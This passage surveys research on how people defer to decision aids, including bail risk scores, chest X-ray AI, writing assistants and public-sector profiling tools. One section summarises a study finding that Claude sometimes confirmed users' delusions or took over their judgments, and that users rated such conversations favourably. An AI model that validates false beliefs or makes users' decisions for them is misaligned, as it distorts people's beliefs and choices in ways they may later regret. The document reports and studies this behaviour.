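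In the experiment, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, about the same as the difference between these two caseworkers. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

A lower threshold is not always worse, because people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, and some may have been too reluctant. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is also small given the margins of error. The evidence-only design took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for plain recommendations.

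An aid can also help before there is a decision to make. Zhang studied 32 professional pilots who had to divert to another airport in a flight simulator. One group received recommendations once an emergency began, another received hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, and a third received both. The rest saw a plain table of airport data. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover because it did not account for heavy traffic there. Pilots with recommendations alone chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the plain table, and pilots with hints fell in between.

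Recommendations alone did not save time compared with hints, because pilots had to check an answer they had not helped to reach. Pilots who received both hints and recommendations decided faster in one scenario, where the recommendation confirmed a plan they had already made. All the pilots who commented on the hints liked them, but opinions on the recommendations were divided. The comparisons are rough, with only about eight pilots per version, but the interviews help to explain them. Pilots said that choosing an airport was easier than gathering the information from scattered sources, and they praised even the plain table for putting that information in one place. The caseworker might similarly gain more from a screen that shows the employer's letter beside the March deposits than from a better fraud score.

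## Whether people feel in control, and whether they are right

After changing the caseworker's screen, the benefits office could ask her whether she feels in control of her decisions. Her answer would show who is deciding only if people can sense how much they contribute to a result.

Psychologists use the term sense of agency for the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. They distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgment of agency. The feeling comes with the action. When you press a switch and the light comes on, you don't wonder who did it. The judgment comes afterwards, when you think about what happened and decide whether you caused it. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) gives the example of a soldier in a firing squad. He knows at once whether he pulled the trigger, but he may doubt whether he shot the prisoner, because one of the rifles may hold a blank.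 The caseworker likewise knows that she clicked "accept", but has to work out whether her click affected the decision.

### Measuring a feeling

Researchers measure the judgment of agency by asking people to rate how much they caused something. To measure the feeling of agency, they usually rely on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In one method, people report when they pressed a key and when they heard a tone. If the key causes the tone, they place the keypress later and the tone earlier than when each happens alone. In a quicker method, people estimate the gap between the two. The more they underestimate it, for example by judging a gap of 500 milliseconds to be 450, the stronger researchers take their feeling of agency to be.

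That reading is in dispute. In an early experiment, researchers made people move by stimulating the brain with a magnet, and the gap seemed longer instead of shorter, which suggested that binding depends on intention. But according to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024), the shortening also disappeared when people believed that their action had not caused the tone, so belief in a cause may be enough. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to newer experiments that found similar binding without any intended action. In *Temporal binding as multisensory integration*, Klaffehn, Sellmann and colleagues (2021) argue that people merge related signals into one event, by the same process that makes a ventriloquist's voice seem to come from the puppet. A shortened gap is therefore good evidence that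 someone has linked two events, but weaker evidence that they felt in control of them.

### Automating a flight task step by step

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) was the first study to use binding to study automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it around other traffic. To do this by hand, they chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. In other versions, the computer chose the heading, or chose and entered it, or did everything. Participants then estimated the time between the button press and a message reporting the result. After every nine manoeuvres, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused them.

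Each time the computer took over another step, the gap seemed longer and the ratings fell. Participants pressed the same button in three of the four versions, so the decline was not only due to losing the final action. People who only engaged the computer's choice felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than people who had chosen the heading. A caseworker who clicks "accept" on a proposal she did not help form is in much the same position.

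The experiment was small, and automation made no clear difference to the time estimates when the real gap was only 750 milliseconds. The effort of choosing a heading might also affect how long the next second or two seems. But the ratings do not depend on perception of time, and they followed the actual division of work.

### Giving a computer an instruction

People often tell a computer what to do and leave it to act. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) ran two online experiments on this in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Participants underestimated the time between their keypress and the beep, estimated the time between the beep and the voice about correctly, and overestimated the time between the voice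 and the movement.

The second experiment, with 50 people, turned the task into a game. A ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points, and the voice responded directly to the keypress. In some rounds participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants again gave shortened estimates of the gap between their keypress and the voice, but not of the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no reliable difference to either estimate.

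Participants who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement. After pressing the space bar, they mostly said that they had not, whether they won or lost points. Didion and her colleagues conclude that people feel agency over a computer's first response but not over the final outcome, though they still judge that they caused the outcome when it is meaningful and their instruction is specific.

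The evidence is stronger for the specific instruction than for the meaningful outcome. The researchers had no meaningless outcome to compare, because every movement in the game carried points and they did not ask for judgments in the first experiment. It is also uncertain whether participants lacked a feeling of control over the final outcome. They estimated the gap between the voice and the movement, neither of which was their own action, rather than the gap between their keypress and the movement.

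The participants' judgments were sensible, because an arrow key determined where the ghost went, while the space bar only started it moving. The outcome depended on their reasons, as the tracking condition requires, only when they used the arrows.

Didion and colleagues recommend adding friction to make people consider their responsibility before they give an instruction. That might make the caseworker more careful, but it could also leave her feeling responsible for decisions she has no time to make. Ticking a box labeled "I take responsibility for this suspension" would not help her read the employer's letter.

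### Feeling in control and taking risks

A sense of control may also change how people act. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested this with a game in which students inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a little money, but a balloon that bursts earns nothing. When students pumped by hand, they averaged 17.0 pumps on balloons that didn't burst. When the computer kept pumping until they stopped it, the average fell to 14.8. Students were therefore more cautious when supervising the computer, although they may have been allowing for their own reaction time.

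In the second experiment, the computer did all the pumping, and Chen and Zhang varied only how much choice the 43 students had in starting it. Average ratings of control rose from 3.8 out of 7 when the computer started by itself to 5.1 when students chose both when to start and which key to use. But these choices did not affect their winnings. Students could stop the pumping whenever they liked in every version, so they always had the same control over the money.

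Students who felt more in control also pumped the balloons more, and Chen and Zhang conclude that the sense of agency explains the effect of automation on risk-taking. But students rated their control after finishing each balloon, and the analysis covered only balloons that had not burst, so banking a large sum may have made students feel in control. Risk-taking also did not keep rising with the ratings, as students with the most choice did not pump reliably more than students with the least.

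A third experiment added a warning when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. As the chance of a warning rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the average number of pumps rose from 32.5 to 37.4, and students rated their control slightly higher. Bursts did not become reliably more common. A student who saw the warning at pump 20 knew that the balloon would probably last to about 40, so pumping further was not reckless, and the student really did have more control.

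*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) had found the reverse, that people felt more in control when assistance was less reliable. Chen and Zhang suggest the kind of error matters. The earlier experiment varied false alarms, which may make people work harder to check for themselves. Theirs varied missed warnings, which leave people with less information. If so, a rise in reported control could mean either that a program has improved or that its users have learned to doubt it.

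### Comparing felt and measured contributions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated how much people contributed to decisions and compared this with what those people believed. Their measure is

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice and Y is the aid's recommendation. The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the choice is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the recommendation. If the caseworker always follows the program, no uncertainty remains and her share is zero. If her choices are unrelated to its recommendations, her share is 100 per cent. Suppose the program recommends suspension for half the files and continued payment for the rest, and she follows each recommendation 90 per cent of the time. Her choice starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.47 remains, so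 her share is 47 per cent.

In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, 60 students inspected simulated factory items and rejected the ones that looked too long. A decision aid showed a red or green light as a second opinion. The task was harder for half of the students, and each student worked with both a weak aid, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and an accurate one, which was right 87 per cent. The table compares the share students should have contributed for the best results, the share they actually contributed, and their ratings of their own contribution.

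| Student's task | Aid | Best share | Actual share | Own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Harder | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Harder | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The ratings fall in the same order as the actual shares, so students had a good sense of when they were contributing more. But students with the harder task and the accurate aid contributed too much, and would have done better to copy the light every time.

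Unlike the caseworker, these students repeated one simple task 100 times with each aid and learned after every answer whether they were right. Even so, their ratings depended more on how good the aid seemed than on how much they had contributed. A caseworker who thinks poorly of the program might therefore feel that her decisions are her own while accepting nearly everything it proposes.

Like the agreement rate, the measure can count independent agreement as the program's influence. A caseworker who investigates every file and reaches the same conclusions as the program on her own will seem to have contributed little.

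### Free to reject, but not to choose the topic

Students in the factory task could see the recommendation and decide how much weight to give it. Influence is harder to notice when an aid supplies the ideas. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing short opinion pieces about social media with an AI that completed their sentences. The researchers had instructed the AI to favour one side. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying each one's session, and analysed logs from 1,291 other sessions, about a third of them without AI.

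Writers in the interviews felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One denied being influenced, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." But the suggestions appeared whenever writers paused to think, and many stopped developing their own ideas and instead considered whether they agreed with the AI's. In the logs, writers with a critical AI wrote more about addiction and bullying, and writers with a positive one wrote more about global connections. Some writers rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so even a rejected suggestion could determine what they wrote about.

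The writers were right that they could refuse any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the AI showed them. Similarly, the caseworker can reject a proposal based on the March deposits and still spend all her time on those deposits, without asking whether the man's rent has gone up.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which biased suggestions moved writers' own attitudes towards the AI's position. Most writers did not notice the bias or its effect on them.

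People who know that AI misrepresents them may still choose to use it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI. Readers thought people who wrote with AI were more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions writers objected to, writers accepted less of the text. People may reasonably prefer a polished paragraph to one that represents them exactly, so their preference is not evidence that the paragraph expresses their views.

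### What chatbot users rate highly

Outside the laboratory, people ask chatbots what to believe about a colleague or what to write to a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. AI models classified the conversations so that no one had to read them.

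The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. For example, a user who asks Claude to draft a message is not disempowered if they send it because it expresses what they mean.

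A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation had this potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to it. The most common severe kind was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software development.

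The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found users who had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and users who had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the problem, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

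To measure user satisfaction, Sharma and her colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received a smaller share than average.

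This difference makes sense because people can regret a message once they see its effects, but someone who holds a false belief does not know it is false. The method also partly explains the difference, since the researchers often relied on users' expressions of regret to identify actions that went against their values.

Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as showing that users rate conversations favourably while their beliefs, values or actions drift away from reality. That overstates the finding, because most of the highly rated conversations showed only the potential for such drift. People who volunteer ratings may also differ from other users. The raters judged whole conversations without an alternative answer to compare, so they may have liked something other than Claude's agreement or its readiness to decide for them.

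The ratings still matter if developers train chatbots to earn them. Sharma and her colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as those that take over people's judgments. Selecting the Claude answers it scored highest had little effect on how many were disempowering.

### What the office could learn by asking

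If the caseworker says she has lost control, the office should take her seriously. In both the flight task and the factory task, people rated their control lower as their part in the decision shrank. If her ratings drop after she starts using a new screen, the office has good reason to check what part of the decision she has lost.

A high rating is much weaker evidence. A user may feel in control because she can reject any proposal, even if she almost never has time to find a reason to reject one. She may be satisfied because the program saves her effort, or because it usually confirms what she already suspected. Using an aid can also inflate her confidence, as it did for Shaw and Nave's participants.

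If she were asked what she would have done with the warehouse worker's claim without the program, she could only guess. She handles some files without scores to keep in practice, and these would give better evidence if the office picked them at random and hid the program's proposals too. If she suspended 30 per cent of payments on those files and 90 per cent on the others, the program would account for most of her suspensions, even if she felt fully in control.

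## Randomised trials with judges and radiologists

Researchers can measure how much a program influences people's decisions by hiding its proposals in randomly chosen cases. The rate at which people agree with the program doesn't measure this, because they might have made the same decisions without it. Researchers have run such trials with judges setting bail and radiologists reading chest X-rays.

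### The Dane County bail trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer holds a short hearing to set the terms of the person's release before trial. The officer can accept a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court and requires no payment, or require cash bail, which the person must deposit before going free.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use for pretrial release decisions. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and another for the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

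The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not choose which cases came with a printout, because only the clerk knew which number came next. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

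Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, counted how often judges agreed with the recommendation in 1,891 first arrests. Staff calculated the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so the count covered both groups of cases.

| Recommendation and decision | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
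| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| **Agreement** | **659 (69.9%)** | **716 (75.5%)** |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9 per cent when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 points. A court's usual log would include only the 75.5 per cent figure, so it could not be used to work out how much the recommendation changed the judge's decisions.

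This is a net figure, so seeing the PSA changed at least about one decision in 18, and more if it sometimes pushed the judge away from its recommendation. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25 per cent without the PSA and 26 per cent with it, because the changes went in both directions. Showing the PSA raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43 to 52 per cent in cases where it recommended cash bail, and lowered it from 15 to 11 per cent where it recommended a signature bond.

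Close cases are a likely place for such changes. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing for a man accused of attacking his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the public defender wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered the signature bond. But nobody can tell from the hearing alone what the official would have done without the printout.

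### Outcomes that nobody sees

Changing a judge's decisions is useful only if the new ones are better, and this is hard to check in bail cases. If a man stays in jail because he cannot pay bail, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court if released on a signed promise to do so. The decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which they call the selective labels problem. A judge who set unnecessary bail for hundreds of people might never see evidence of the mistake.

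Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a mistake if the person then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. They can observe the first kind of mistake but not the second. Random assignment still lets them work out how the PSA changed the number of mistakes of the second kind. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which researchers can see turning out well, or needless cash bail. So any rise in successful signature bonds must mean an equal fall in needless bail:

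change in needless bail = successful signature bonds without the PSA − successful signature bonds with it

In the first published counts, from Imai and colleagues, 494 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA (52.4 per cent) got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) in the group with it. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although nobody knows how common it was in either group. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. In total, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way.

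Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcomes, adjusted for the details of each case, and found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The trial therefore showed no sign that the PSA made the judge more accurate, though it could have missed a small benefit or harm.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so its accuracy is harder to establish. It would have given signature bonds to some people for whom the judge set cash bail, and no one knows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers can only calculate the best and worst results the PSA might have had. That range is still enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. In the cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time, and the judge imposed it 25 per cent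 of the time.

Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were clearly better if needless bail is at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from needless bail being one hundredth as bad as the other mistake to one hundred times as bad. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama3, an open language model that is now old, and it too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. But Llama3 had much less information than the judge, because it was not given the police account or the lawyers' arguments.

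James Greiner, one of the investigators, told the Harvard Gazette (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) that the algorithm seemed to have been set too harshly. A different threshold might reduce needless bail, but it would not help the algorithm tell risky people from safe ones.

### The final report and a second trial

These figures come from interim data covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), still used those data, although the trial's final results had come out the year before in Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The final results again showed modest shifts towards the recommendations, with a larger shift for some high-risk people. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent got a signature bond when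 the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not measurably change. New crimes, for example, occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the PSA and 27 per cent without it.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores, so the PSA may have given the judge little useful information. Bail may also have rarely changed what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect prediction of who would miss court could barely have reduced the number who did. The lack of better outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the judge should have followed the PSA more closely.

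Before this answer was available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that from January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

Showing the judge the PSA score in every case may have a different effect from the one measured in the trial. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that one judge decided all the cases and saw the score in only half of them. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently may ignore a score that is often missing, and might rely on it more if it were always available. Or the judge may learn the tool's patterns and apply them to cases without a score, which would also make the trial underestimate the tool's influence. The prosecution and defence saw the PSA whenever the judge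 did, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

A second trial by some of the same researchers, in four Utah counties, shows that an agreement rate reveals little about how much a tool influences judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The judges' decisions were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, the reverse of Dane County. By subtraction from the published shares, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 42 per cent of cases when they did not see it and 48 per cent when they did. Agreement was far lower than in Dane County, but seeing the recommendation raised it by almost the same amount, about 6 percentage points.

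Most of the change in Utah was an increase in release without bail, from about 18 to 24 per cent of cases. Whether that was an improvement again depends on how much harm people attribute to cash bail. The Utah paper also argues that judges need a different kind of score. The PSA estimates how likely someone is to get into trouble if released without bail, but a judge deciding whether to impose bail needs to know whether bail would prevent it.

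### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Radiologists are easier to study than judges in one respect, because their decisions don't prevent researchers from learning the right answer. Researchers can give them old X-rays and compare their readings with those of a panel of experts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did this in an experiment they first reported in 2023, and later released the data publicly. The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding, such as pneumonia or a rib fracture. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which made four conditions.

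*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) describes the public data, which cover 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases in three designs.

| Radiologists | How the experiment compared readings with and without AI |
|---|---|
| 159 | Each read 30 cases without AI and a different 30 with it |
| 33 | Each read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in separate sessions |
| 35 | Each read 50 cases without AI, then read them again with it |

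According to Kovach and colleagues' summary of the original study, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own first opinion, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". They also double-counted evidence that they and the AI had both drawn from the same image, an error known as correlation neglect. If a radiologist thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia and the AI's prediction should raise that to 60 per cent, automation neglect might lead the radiologist to stop at 45.

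The evidence for these two habits depends on a model of how people revise their beliefs, which fitted the radiologists' answers better than 11 alternatives did. But when Kovach and colleagues tested the model on people judging ages from photographs, two other models predicted the average answers better. This result makes the finding about radiologists less secure than a simple count of right and wrong answers would be, but does not overturn it, because the people judging ages were not experts and saw only a brief recommendation.

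Martin made such a count by treating any probability above 50 per cent as a "yes". The radiologists were right 90.09 per cent of the time without AI and 90.61 per cent with it, so assistance removed about one error in twenty. Some of that gain may come from the third design, in which radiologists had AI only on their second look at a case. The count also leaves out some useful changes, such as a radiologist going from 55 to 95 per cent sure of a real fracture, because both answers count as "yes".

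Small average gains can hide differences between people. Martin compared each radiologist's gain from AI with their accuracy without it and their calibration, meaning how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy. Suppose two radiologists are both right 90 per cent of the time, but one is 90 per cent sure on average and the other 98. The first is better calibrated and, in Martin's results, would tend to gain more from AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more. Among those with similar calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained about 0.7 points less.

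Less accurate radiologists may benefit more from AI because they have more mistakes to correct, and well-calibrated ones may benefit more because they have a better idea of when to take advice. A radiologist who happened to read one case badly would look both less able and more improved by AI on that case, so Martin measured the traits on each radiologist's other cases.

The pattern is still tentative. An earlier analysis by Yu and colleagues, of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, found that performance without AI did not consistently predict who benefited. In a group of 140 that may match theirs, Martin found both relationships in the same direction as in the full sample, but chance could explain them. A different measure of calibration also gave a weaker result. The evidence is not yet strong enough for a hospital to use these traits to choose which radiologists get AI.

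### Why professionals often kept to their own judgment

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a chatbot followed about three quarters of its wrong answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the 6-point shift among judges or the half-point gain among radiologists, because Shaw and Nave counted how often people followed planted errors, while the trials averaged over all the advice, good and bad. A small average effect does not show that people ignored the AI, since they may have often followed both its good and its bad advice. Suppose the AI is right about 90 per cent of findings. If it raised radiologists' accuracy by 2.8 points on those and lowered it by 20 points on the rest, the overall gain would be the 0.52 points that Martin found. Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often went along with planted errors, so training in a field does not by itself prevent this.

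Still, the judges had reasons to hold back. The Dane County judge could learn about a person's criminal record in other ways, so the PSA may have added little. Its predictions were also weak. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which the usual measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. That measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to misbehave than to one who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

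Judges may also have information that a tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give signs of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples, but warn that tiredness or a defendant's manner can also sway a judge. Their review finds that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence on when judges are right to override them.

Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because the Utah judges disagreed with the PSA more than half the time without meeting defendants or hearing lawyers. Some of that disagreement was probably about values. A judge who thinks a new crime is far worse than unnecessary bail may set bail even for someone the PSA rates as fairly safe. This kind of disagreement doesn't arise with bat-and-ball puzzles, because everyone wants the same right answer.

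Relying on their own judgment had different results for the judge and the radiologists. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were too harsh, so the judge spared some people needless bail by not following them. Yet Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA helped the judge reject the right recommendations. If the radiologists did give the AI too little weight, they missed some of the accuracy it could have added.

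## Override records from hospitals and public offices

Most offices that use decision aids never run a trial. Instead, they log what the system proposed and how staff responded, and these logs often contain very few overrides. A manager can cite such a log as proof that the system works well, though a critic can use it to argue that the staff have stopped thinking.

### Staff who almost never object

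From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a computer program to rate how employable each unemployed person was. People with a middling rating could apply for the widest range of help, while those with the lowest rating, about a third of the total, could get almost none.

The program used answers to 24 questions. It took eight from existing records, and a job counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. The unemployed person could not appeal the resulting rating. The counsellor could change it but had to type in a reason, and the screen displayed a green warning that the system recorded every change.

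Counsellors changed a rating in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to an early ministry figure in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Corrections later stayed below 4 per cent. In *Time to Question if We Should*, Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report the early result as staff accepting 99.4 per cent of ratings. The tool therefore ran "on an almost automated basis", even when counsellors knew that a rating was wrong.

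The counsellors had little time to do anything else. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day.

The 99.4 per cent does not mean that staff approved of the ratings. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Counsellors also knew they could object, since about half of them had changed a rating at least once. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) traces their reluctance to do so to government policy and the way job centres were run. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska,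 2025) criticises earlier research on over-reliance for concentrating on the limits of human thinking and neglecting such causes. That criticism fits this case well, because training in spotting errors would not help a counsellor who knowingly accepts a wrong rating.

Counsellors could also influence the result less visibly, through the answers they chose to enter. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among its 22 possible answers. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. Others sometimes picked answers to get the rating they wanted, and the log would record the result as an acceptance.

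The acceptance rate therefore overstates how far the program replaced the counsellors' judgment. But counsellors could hardly review a case carefully while choosing answers in a four-minute interview. The ministry also advised them to hide the list of answers from the unemployed person, who then could not correct a bad choice.

Spanish police have a similar record with VioGén, a program that estimates the risk of further violence against women who have reported abuse by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the program assigns one of five risk levels, each with its own protective measures, such as patrols. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, cites a 2022 report by the research group Eticas, which found that officers changed only about 5 per cent of the levels. Changing a level meant writing an extra report,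 and the specialised units were already overloaded.

Officers could raise a level but not lower it, so the log records only one of the two ways in which they might disagree with the machine. If they thought that 5 per cent of the levels were too low and another 15 per cent too high, the log would still show 5 per cent. Martínez Cristóbal reads that figure as submission to the machine, but it may understate how often officers disagreed. The ban on lowering levels has a sensible purpose, because it stops an officer who takes a threat too lightly from reducing a woman's protection.

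### Judging a system by its design

For some tools, the public debate has no override rate to draw on. One is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses to recommend what immigration officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about it. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these features, combined with targets and backlogs, push officials towards rubber-stamping.

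The benefits office's form creates the same imbalance. This imbalance is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show how often officials accept recommendations they should have rejected, and Privacy International gives no rate.

The Home Office had already defended IPIC in a dispute about access to documents. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, that a member of staff considers every recommendation, according to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The department said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It added that accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because an official still has to enter the action in another system. It also said that IPIC only suggests which case an official should work on next and does not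 recommend whether to grant someone bail or approve an application.

The ICO accepted this account in a ruling that let the Home Office keep parts of the documents secret. It was not testing how officials behave when a recommendation is wrong, and the Home Office's yearly check of a random sample of IPIC's data or rules would not test that either. The lack of a target for acceptances is also less reassuring if officials must get through a certain number of cases, since accepting is quicker.

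Privacy International replies that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. Both accounts could be true. A tool can put a man's bail conditions at the top of an official's list without proposing what to do about them, though the order of cases still matters to him.

In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool, used to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group argues, among other things, that human review is inadequate and that the Home Office may in some cases be making decisions by software alone. By May 2026, the group had reported no outcome. In October 2026, Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, still listed IPIC among the tools that the immigration system was using or trying out.

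Catalan prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, escape, attack someone in prison or harm themselves. Boards of prison staff consult the ratings when they propose temporary leave or parole, and the ratings feature prominently in the reports to the supervising judge. Martínez Cristóbal argues that judges defer to the tool almost completely, because a judge who releases a prisoner rated as high-risk will take the blame if the prisoner commits a violent crime.

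That fear is plausible, but the article gives no figures for how often boards or judges depart from a rating. Fear of blame would also explain only why they follow high ratings, and RisCanvi's worst mistakes seem to be ratings that are too low. In a 2024 audit that Martínez Cristóbal summarises, the full assessment missed 72 per cent of the prisoners who were a risk for violent reoffending, because the designers had tried to avoid labelling harmless prisoners as dangerous. A judge who relied on low ratings would repeat those mistakes without feeling any pressure to agree.

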